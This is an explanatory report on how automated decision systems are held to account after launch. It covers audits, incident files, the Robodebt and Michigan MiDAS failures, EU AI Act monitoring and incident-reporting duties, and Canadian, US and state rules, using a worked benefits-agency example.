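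In May 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) called for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use to check strategic goods passing through the country. The court found it hard to establish how far the checks prevent misuse of the goods abroad, and rated the export control policy "matig" (moderate). This audit went further than the 2022 requirements because it examined whether the checks achieve their purpose. Another of the court's 2026 reports covers iTrechter, an algorithm used by the police. In June, parliament's digital affairs committee sent the court questions about that report and others (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Such questions give ministries a reason to act on findings, which an unpublished private audit does not.

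An audit office also has to know which systems exist. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026), so auditors may not learn about a system that an agency overlooks.

### Independence, and the charge of certifying paperwork

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor known for harsh reports may find less work. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", even when race or sex was unknown for most applicants. They found no published audit in which it had declared a failure. Clients that failed could have kept their reports private, which could explain this without any dishonesty by the auditor. A regulator could remove both problems by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and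 receiving every report directly.

An audit's independence depends on more than who pays for it. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues, whose agreement with pymetrics gave it no power to edit or veto their work, later found adverse impact in many positions. Funding may have contributed to the difference, but access also mattered, because the earlier team examined how the company trained seven models, while the later team had results for millions of real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received a negative recommendation for all of them, which is more than chance would produce. They could not have found this with data from a single employer.

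A more basic problem is that an audit limited to documents doesn't show whether a system's decisions are sound. An employer can satisfy Local Law 144 with a table of ratios calculated from other companies' applicants, and an agency can have a complete set of policies while a quarter of its decisions to stop payments are wrong. This is less of a problem when auditors decide a sample of cases afresh, as in the benefits example. Missing records also matter, because without the payroll data missing from those 12 files, nobody could tell whether the claimants had wrongly lost their money.

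Wright and colleagues argue that even a flawed audit law can make employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tool. One employer told them that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Whether applicants gained depends on how biased the employer's recruiters are, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

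## Incident records, complaints and corrections

Claimants and officials run into a system's mistakes every week, while an audit may come once a year. An organisation can learn from those mistakes only if someone records them and looks for what they have in common.

An incident is an event in which a system, or the way people use it, harms someone or breaks a rule. A near miss is a fault that somebody catches before it does harm. A complaint is a person's statement that something has gone wrong, whether or not it has. A systemic error is a fault whose cause extends beyond the case where someone found it.

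At the benefits agency, each of the 60 payments that officials wrongly stop in a month is an incident, and each of the 240 wrong flags they clear is a near miss. Only 15 of the 60 people appeal and win, so an agency that relied on successful appeals to find incidents would miss the other 45. The agency can't investigate all 240 near misses individually, but officials can record why each flag was wrong, and a monthly count of the reasons would show any that recur.

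### From one appeal to a repaired system

The claimant in claim 20417 won on 17 April because a payroll file had counted each payment twice. The same error might affect anyone else in that payroll file, so suppose the agency opens an incident file rather than just paying the arrears and closing the case. When the agency closes the incident file in September, its fields might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
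|---|---|
| Linked cases | Claim 20417 and 58 others |
| Dates | First harm 14 January; first sign 16 January; logged 17 April |
| How it came to light | A claimant's appeal |
| System and data | Risk model 4.2; payroll batches 109, 114 and 118 |
| Harm | 59 people lost benefit, for 35 days on average |
| Severity | Level 3, set by the duty manager on 17 April |
| Immediate action | No payment stops on payroll data alone |
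| Search | Every payroll batch since the feed began; all claims, flagged or not |
| Cause | Software added a resent file to the original instead of replacing it; officials had no second source for earnings |
| Repair | Resent files replace the original; officials obtain payslips before stopping a payment |
| Repayment | €41,300 in benefit and €1,950 in bank charges and late fees; last person paid 4 August |
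| Reports made | Tax authority, 18 April; regulator, if the law requires it |
| Proof of repair | Replay of the three batches; sample of 200 later stops |
| Closed by | A manager who did not work on the repair |

The agency missed a warning. On 16 January an official cleared a flag and noted that the claimant's pay appeared twice, but for three months nobody compared that note with similar ones.

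The severity rating determines who hears about an incident and how quickly. Suppose level 1 is a near miss, level 2 is harm from a cause confined to one case, level 3 is harm from a cause that may affect others, and level 4 is a death, serious harm to health or unlawful treatment of a group. It is safer to start claim 20417 at level 3, even though the known harm fits level 2, because nobody knows how many people the fault has affected until someone has searched. Staff can lower the rating if the search finds no one else.

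The agency starts its search with the batch number in the decision record. Batch 118 contains 18 of the 59 wrongly stopped payments, and the agency finds the other 41 only by looking for the same fault in earlier batches. Across the three batches, 480 claims had doubled earnings. The model flagged 130 of these, and officials cleared 71 of the flags. The other 350 claims stayed below the threshold, but the agency should check them too, in case the false earnings reduced anyone's benefit.

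The agency should then correct the 59 cases itself. If it only invited people to appeal, and a third did so, as in its ordinary cases, about 39 would stay unpaid. The person in claim 20417 lost €860, which is 43 days of benefit at €20 a day, and incurred a €35 bank charge as a result.

A repair can introduce a new fault. If the new software deleted any payment that matched another, it would also delete the payment for the second of two genuine shifts paid at the same rate on the same day. The agency therefore reruns the three faulty batches on a test copy and checks that all 480 earnings figures are correct. It also adds some claims with genuine matching payments to check that the software keeps both payments.

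In March, doubled pay caused 18 of the 240 stops, or 7.5%. Officials reinvestigate a random 200 stops made after the repair and find none with this cause. At 95% confidence, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%, or three or four people a month. The repair has clearly helped, but it may not have removed the fault entirely.

### Robodebt: the warnings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their yearly earnings across fortnights, produced almost every kind of warning sign that an incident process should catch. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on it in July 2023. The following timeline comes mainly from the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times'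 *Report* (2023).

| When | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the law, which required actual fortnightly income | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people made contact | The department launched the full online system in 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots |
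| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reported false debts and a suicide, and the main welfare body wrote to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme |
| 2016 onwards | Tribunal members set debts aside because averages didn't prove them | The department dealt with those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
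| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging couldn't establish the debt of a person who was suing | The department recalculated that person's debt as zero |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone couldn't prove a debt | In November the government stopped raising debts solely on averages |

The department's own data should also have alarmed it. In early 2017, a government lawyer defended averaging as a last resort for people who gave no information. But on 27 January 2017, the department's data showed that 76% of people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging. Anyone with this data could see that averaging had become the normal method, without knowing the correct debt in any individual case.

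*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and around 114 that accepted it. Appellants aren't a random sample, so we can't use these numbers to estimate what share of all debts were wrong. But in March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, held that averaging couldn't prove a debt in law. That reasoning applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone, so one sound decision of this kind was enough to show that the error was systemic.

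The department neither appealed against Carney's decision nor told the tribunal about it in later cases. First-tier decisions were unpublished, so other claimants couldn't cite it. The department's lawyers generally found no legal error to appeal against. In May 2018, one recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department kept averaging, on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected it.

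The manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Staff could also have sorted the decisions by the reason a debt failed, and "averaging" would have appeared hundreds of times.

An outside check made things worse when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. The commission found that both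 had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but said there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute. A form or severity scale would not have stopped people who wanted to hide the problem, but an incident file that outsiders could inspect would have made it harder to hide.

The government refunded about A$750 million to some 381,000 people. The Federal Court approved an initial class action settlement of A$112 million in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In June 2026 it approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered for it, according to The New Daily (2026), an average of A$3,800 each. People who choose a fixed payment should get it by March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until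 at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped relying on averaged income alone. The original budget measure was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended publishing important first-tier decisions and giving front-line staff better ways to report problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* applies the same lesson to every agency whose decisions a tribunal can review.

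Kyrou, who headed the tribunal when he gave his talk, describes a bill that would require the president of the tribunal's successor to report systemic problems to ministers. The new tribunal could also compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou is confident that such measures together would have stopped Robodebt, perhaps as early as March 2017. That seems optimistic, since he acknowledges that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle, which is close to what it did in 2019.

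### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake, but its accusations were more serious. Its unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. The system ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology.

One cause was averaging a quarter's wages over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, would appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that such averaging had caused 72% of the 6,872 fraud findings it had overturned in one part of its review.

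The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its final results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. The cases from the period involved 49,910 people. Appeals had already settled 4,955 cases, and the agency reviewed the rest. The numbers of reversals below are calculated from the agency's percentages.

| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
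|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | About 44,100 |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. The fraud accusation was therefore wrong even where the overpayment was real, which matters to the person accused because fraud carried a penalty as well as repayment.

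The investigators' lower reversal rate suggests that human involvement helped, though they may have received different kinds of cases. It was still a poor safeguard, because the agency later reversed more than two in five of the findings that investigators had handled.

Appeals had pointed to the problem. A state audit of February 2016 found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This figure couldn't establish the error rate by itself, but it was ample reason to pause the system and check a random sample. A second audit found that the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so some couldn't appeal in time. Appeals settled only about 7% of fraud cases, and an official who looked at the number of appeals but not their results could easily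 have thought that most people accepted the findings.

Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state took wages and tax refunds from the people accused, and that some lost their homes or went bankrupt. When people challenged the accusations, lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them.

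The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, took much longer. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). This excluded anyone who first lost money in the system's first 17 months. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Carr puts the class at about 3,000 people, compared with the roughly 40,000 she says the system wrongly accused. If an agency searches for affected people itself, they don't have to depend on a filing deadline.

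### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Neither Australia nor Michigan had to report its system's failures to an AI regulator. The EU's AI Act creates such a duty for high-risk systems. Article 3(49), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
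- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The final deadlines run from when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

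| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The benefits agency should therefore save a copy of the faulty payroll software before fixing it.

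It is uncertain whether a wrongly refused benefit counts as a serious incident. If the model flagged people because of their ethnicity, in breach of EU discrimination law, the third item in the definition would plausibly apply. Claim 20417 is harder to classify because the agency got a fact wrong, which mainly breaches national benefits law. But the GDPR requires accurate personal data and protects a fundamental right, so on a literal reading even a doubled payroll figure might qualify. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that, since it would turn a great many clerical errors into serious incidents. Losing an income could also damage someone's health, but the provider would need reason to suspect the connection, and it may never hear what happened to the person.

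It's also unclear when the agency "becomes aware". The 15 days would end on 4 April if that happened when the payslips arrived on 20 March, or on 2 May if it happened when the agency confirmed the fault.

The wording leaves another gap. Article 73 opens by referring to systems "placed on the Union market", which the Act defines as supply in the course of a commercial activity. An agency that builds a model for its own use puts it into service but doesn't place it on the market. A later paragraph of Article 73 also mentions systems put into service, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover them. Robodebt might have fallen outside the Act altogether, because dividing a yearly wage by 26 hardly meets the Act's definition of an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs.

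The European Commission had to issue guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. It missed that date and published a draft for consultation in September 2025. The July 2026 amendments left the expired deadline in the text.

Those amendments did change where some reports go. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if it supervises their system. The office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, law enforcement and certain systems of financial institutions. The provider of a claims assistant bought by the benefits agency would report to the AI Office if it had also developed the assistant's language model, and otherwise to the national authority.

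The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where people were harmed. A Polish claimant's case could therefore reach the Irish authority automatically, but that paragraph does not require the AI Office to send it to the Polish authority.

Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority without waiting for the provider. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't require it to rule on individual cases, so a claimant who wants the money back still needs an ordinary appeal.

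### Public incident databases

Organisations can also learn from failures elsewhere, if people describe them in comparable terms. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory, include what happened, the kind and severity of harm, who suffered it and what the system was doing. The framework creates no legal duty and is meant to let governments collect compatible reports while keeping their own laws. The OECD separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could, so a near miss would normally count as a hazard.

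Two public collections of incidents already exist. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, accepts submissions from anyone and links them to published reports. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in the news.

Incident counts in a database are a poor measure of risk because databases rarely record how many decisions the systems made. Suppose a database lists 12 incidents with hiring tools and three with benefits systems in the same year. If the hiring tools assessed 40 million applications and the benefits systems 2 million claims, the rates are 0.3 and 1.5 incidents per million, so the benefits systems' rate is five times as high. The entries also differ in size, because one might describe a single rejected applicant and another all 381,000 people who received Robodebt refunds.

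Incident records also depend on press coverage. A dramatic chatbot error may attract dozens of articles, but a claimant who never learns that a model flagged them cannot tell a journalist about it. A rise in recorded incidents may reflect more harm, more systems in use or more interest from reporters. A lack of recorded incidents is no evidence that a system is safe, since MiDAS made fraud findings for nearly two years before the agency stopped it.

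The databases are more useful for finding failures to test for. Michigan reported in May 2017 that averaging wages had produced thousands of false fraud findings, but Australia kept averaging for another two and a half years.

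## Legal duties to monitor a system after launch

The agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS already held figures that showed signs of the fault. A legal duty to monitor helps in such cases only if someone must check the figures regularly and someone else can intervene when they are bad. Most current rules name the responsible organisation, then let it choose the measures and schedule.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of providers and deployers

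Article 72 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to systematically collect and analyze data on the system for as long as it operates. The Act calls this post-market monitoring. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The monitoring must be based on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. It must also be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but the article does not specify which indicators to track, what levels should raise an alarm or how often to check.

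If a company supplies the benefits agency's risk model, it may be able to see the scores, but only the agency knows which stopped payments turned out to be wrong. Article 26(5) therefore requires the deployer, here the agency, to monitor the system also, based on the provider's instructions for use, and to inform the provider where relevant. If the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

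This arrangement depends heavily on the instructions. If they require the agency only to check that the service is running and that flags stay near 500 a month, the agency can follow them exactly and never notice that the €200 earnings rule has cut precision to 24%. Article 26(5) doesn't oblige the agency to establish the right answer for a sample of claims. Before buying a system, the agency should ask for instructions that specify the indicators, the sample sizes and the results that require action.

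Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including those that monitoring reveals. If live data show that 25% of the payments officials stop should have gone through, the provider must reassess the risk of wrongful stops, even if it judged that risk small before launch.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning the written policies and procedures by which an organisation keeps its work up to standard. These must cover post-market monitoring, incident reporting and management's responsibilities. They must also cover the tests the provider runs before, during and after development, and how often it runs them. The provider must therefore commit to a testing schedule, but it can choose a lenient one.

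### What changed in July 2026

The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of the elements each plan must contain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed that power. The Commission must now publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. According to the regulation's explanatory text, the template is voluntary, which lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

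Flexibility in monitoring plans is reasonable because a scoring model and a language model that drafts letters need different indicators, but it may make the plans hard to compare. One supplier of hiring software might track wrongful rejections by sex while its competitor tracks only outages. Without a binding list of indicators, an authority would have to argue from the general wording of Article 72 that the second plan is inadequate.

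The guidance is also due only three months before duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027. A provider needs its plan before launch because the plan is part of the technical documentation. A company that waits for the template will have little time to set up the data feeds the plan relies on.

Smaller providers can meet certain parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, unless they have partner or linked companies. Every provider can scale its procedures to its size, but the procedures must still be rigorous enough for its systems to comply. The amendment also requires the Commission's guidelines on high-risk duties to cover Article 26, so deployers should eventually get advice on what their own monitoring involves.

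### Whether the EU duties apply today

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, have formally applied since 2 August 2026, though published accounts differ on whether they already apply. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 9, 17 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the Act's general date applies to them.

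In practice, however, neither article seems to bind anyone yet. Both address providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A provider would also have to check its system against requirements that don't apply until later.

Article 111(2), on existing systems, supports the same conclusion. The Act covers a high-risk system launched before the postponed date of 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. On the most natural reading, a hiring tool launched in October 2026 is therefore outside Article 72 until such a change.

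| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73 formally apply |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and a template for the monitoring plan are due |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9, 17 and 26 apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles apply to high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

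According to the European Union's explanatory text, the exemption for older systems covers a type and model of system, not just the individual copies already sold. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can sell the same design to 200 more employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption has no end date for private users.

Public bodies have until August 2030 to comply. If the benefits agency kept its current model and nothing improved, officials would wrongly stop 60 payments a month, or about 1,920 in the 32 months from December 2027 to that deadline.

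An old system also stays exempt as long as its design is unchanged, even though its model can still deteriorate, as the benefits agency's did when the rules on declaring earnings changed. A provider might even postpone a worthwhile redesign because it would trigger the monitoring duty. A deployer with an exempt system can still require monitoring in its contract.

### Who sees the results, and what the fines cover

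The Act doesn't require providers to publish their monitoring results, but market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation. The amended Article 77 lets bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain it through those authorities. For example, an equality body that suspected a benefits model of disadvantaging foreign nationals could ask the authority for the provider's monitoring records. If the equality body needs the records for its work, the authority must supply them without undue delay, requesting them from the provider or deployer if necessary. A claimant has no equivalent right to the records.

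Supervision is divided when the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the provider. If the supplier of a claims assistant also developed its language model, for example, the office would supervise the supplier and the national authority would supervise the benefits agency. Each would see only part of the monitoring unless they shared information. The AI Office can order access to a system, inspect premises and require a company to keep data. An order to keep data could stop a provider from deleting its logs after the six-month minimum.

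National authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its main obligations. Article 72 isn't on the list of those obligations, but the duty to have a quality management system is. That system must cover post-market monitoring, so a provider with no monitoring system would probably be liable anyway. Deployers face the same maximum for breaching Article 26, but each country decides how far it can fine its own public bodies.

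The position is clearer for companies supervised by the AI Office, because the new Article 75c allows fines at this level for infringing any applicable provision, whether or not it is on the list. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for slightly larger "small mid-cap" ones, the lower of the two limits applies, so such a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million.

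The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that withholds information or fails to correct a breach. At the maximum of 5% of average daily turnover, the larger company would pay about €274,000 a day. These penalties may matter more than the single fine because the total grows with each day of delay.

### Quality-management standards

A provider could meet Article 17 more easily if a recognised standard specified what a quality management system must contain. European standards bodies are preparing one for the AI Act, prEN 18286. It went out for public enquiry in October 2025, a stage at which national standards bodies comment on the draft. A provider gets the legal benefit of a harmonised standard only after the Commission publishes a reference to the finished version in the EU's Official Journal. In July 2026, the EU still gave the delay in standards as a main reason for postponing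 the high-risk duties.

Organisations can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires them to decide what to monitor and how and when to do it, to carry out internal audits, and to have management review the results. A benefits agency could meet those requirements while monitoring only how quickly it processes claims.

A good quality-management standard can make monitoring harder to neglect. If an agency's procedure requires a monthly sample of 200 stopped payments and the March sample is missing, an auditor can find that out in minutes without knowing anything about the model.

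### Canada's directive

Canada's monitoring duty is already in effect. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes a named senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for each federal system it covers. It applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. The government amended it on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and senior-level accountability.

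The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) compares the 2023 text with a draft amendment. In both versions, departments must develop processes to monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis", to guard against unintended results and verify that the system complies with the law. The draft also requires them to guard against unfair outcomes and verify compliance with human rights obligations. Neither version sets an interval, so a department could plausibly comply by checking once a year.

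The draft also proposed a new duty to document clients' complaints, unexpected impacts, and cases where staff override the system. Departments would have to use these records, along with their monitoring results, to identify and correct problems. Such a duty might have helped with Robodebt, where staff treated successful appeals as isolated cases. But people only complain about or override errors they notice, so departments would still need random checks.

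Another proposed clause would require departments to obtain and keep every released version of the software components they use, whether bought or written in-house, so that investigators can rerun old decisions. The 2023 text required this only for proprietary components. Both texts also preserve the government's right to test proprietary systems and to let outsiders audit them, which many buyers fail to secure in their contracts.

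Clause numbers differ between versions. Peer review was clause 6.3.5 in the 2023 text and 6.3.6 in the draft, but the Government of Canada's peer review guide now cites it as 6.3.7. The final amendment therefore differed from the draft in at least its numbering, so the draft's wording is evidence only of what the government proposed.

Canadian federal departments must review their Algorithmic Impact Assessment on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, a person had to make the final decision at impact levels 3 and 4. A level 4 system also needed approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration.

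### What Canada's reviews found

Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat is supposed to review the Directive on Automated Decision-Making every two years. These reviews have mainly examined the rules, so they are weak evidence of whether departments follow them. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed periodic review, peer review, contingency planning and the timing of impact assessments among the directive's challenges and risks.

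The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's next review, the *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), addressed compliance more directly and set a goal to "increase and verify departmental compliance". It proposed that the responsible official sign a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the secretariat, which would publish an annual overview. The proposal suggests that, five years after the directive took effect, the secretariat had no routine way to confirm compliance. The review's discussion of the problem doesn't give the number of departments that had failed to monitor their systems.

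A signed summary would make it harder for an official to claim ignorance later. But departments would submit it before the system launched, so it couldn't contain results from live use. The proposed clause would not have required a second summary if performance later fell. A yearly update with the latest error rates would be a better check on the monitoring duty.

The directive's sanctions are administrative. The 2023 text allowed any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considered appropriate. The 2024 draft removed that section because a broader government policy already covered consequences. Someone harmed by a system therefore has to rely on an appeal or a court.

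### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply, so the practices have applied in full since April 2026.

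The memorandum's practices include testing before launch, an impact assessment, human oversight, staff training and a way for people to appeal. After launch, the agency must monitor performance and possible harms through testing and periodic human review. It must look for changes in the system, the data and the setting where staff use the system. That wording would cover the €200 earnings rule. The memorandum doesn't set a fixed interval or a maximum error rate.

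An agency that doesn't follow the minimum practices must stop using the system for that purpose. For a public body, this is probably a stronger sanction than a fine, because a fine would only move public money between accounts. Stopping use also protects people from further decisions by the system while the agency fixes the problem.

The weakness is that the agency largely judges its own compliance. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice if a written assessment finds that following it would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, though the agency must report waivers to OMB. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt, even though a pilot such as Amsterdam's can affect well over a thousand people. The memorandum covers only federal agencies' own use, so it would not have covered MiDAS, a state system.

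### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making cover businesses, not public agencies. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main rules, which require them to notify people, give them access to information and, in many cases, let them opt out.

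Those rules contain no general duty to measure errors in operation. The closest equivalent is the risk assessment, which a business must review at least every three years and update within 45 days of a material change. This duty began on 1 January 2026 for new activities, but businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities already under way. Three years is far too long for a monitoring interval. At the benefits agency's rate, a system would wrongly stop 2,160 payments in that time.

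An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out from certain hiring tools if the tool works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This exception gives employers a reason to monitor more often, because they will need evidence to rely on it, and test results from several years ago may not persuade a regulator. The state's employment rules on bias testing create a similar incentive.

The text of Colorado's 2024 AI law went further, requiring deployers of high-risk systems to maintain a risk management programme and review each system at least once a year for algorithmic discrimination. If a deployer found discrimination, it had to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The annual review was a modest but fixed requirement, and an investigator could easily establish whether it had taken place.

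Legislators postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026. The date and content have been politically contested since the law passed, so a company should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 wording.

### Australia's proposals

Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. A federal framework began in July 2026, and a private member's bill followed in September 2026, though the bill creates no duty unless Parliament passes it.

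The recommendation for an outside monitor is especially important because the department kept using averaging despite ample evidence against it. An outside body could have demanded the same figures and questioned the method.

### The duties side by side

| Rule | Who monitors, and what | How often | Who sees the result | Main sanction | In effect on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider: performance and continued compliance | Throughout the system's life; provider sets the schedule | Authorities, on request | Fines, directly or through Article 17 | Formally yes, but apparently binds no provider yet |
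| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer: operation, following the instructions for use | No fixed interval | Provider; authority if there is a risk | Fines; public bodies may be exempt | No, starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Canada's directive | Federal department: outcomes and legal compliance | On a schedule the department sets | Department; public, in part | Administrative measures | Yes |
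| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency: performance and possible harms | Periodically | Agency; OMB | Agency must stop non-compliant use | Yes |
| California privacy rules | Business: risks of its data use | At least every three years, and after material changes | State authorities | Fines | Partly; main decision rules start 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Deployer: algorithmic discrimination | At least yearly | Attorney general, if there is discrimination | Action by the attorney general | Postponed to 30 June 2026; check the current statute |
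| Australia's 2026 bill | Proposal only | – | – | – | No, unless Parliament passes it |

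## Public registers and notices to affected people

Most monitoring results that these laws require stay with the organisation or go to a regulator. The public can look for a system in a register, a published list of the automated or AI systems that public bodies use, with set fields for each. A person whose case a system has handled may also get a notice or an explanation.

Public registers and notices to affected people serve different purposes. In claim 20417, the claimant needed to know that the agency had relied on payroll earnings of €1,280, because payslips could disprove that figure. The figure reveals little about the system as a whole. An MP or journalist would want to know that 25% of the payments the agency stops should have gone through, although that percentage wouldn't win the claimant's appeal.

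### What the registers contain

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for describing a single tool. It is mandatory for all government departments and for their agencies that serve the public, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires these bodies to publish a record for any tool in pilot or live use that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting them. This includes tools that only score or sort cases, so a UK version of the benefits agency's model would need a record.

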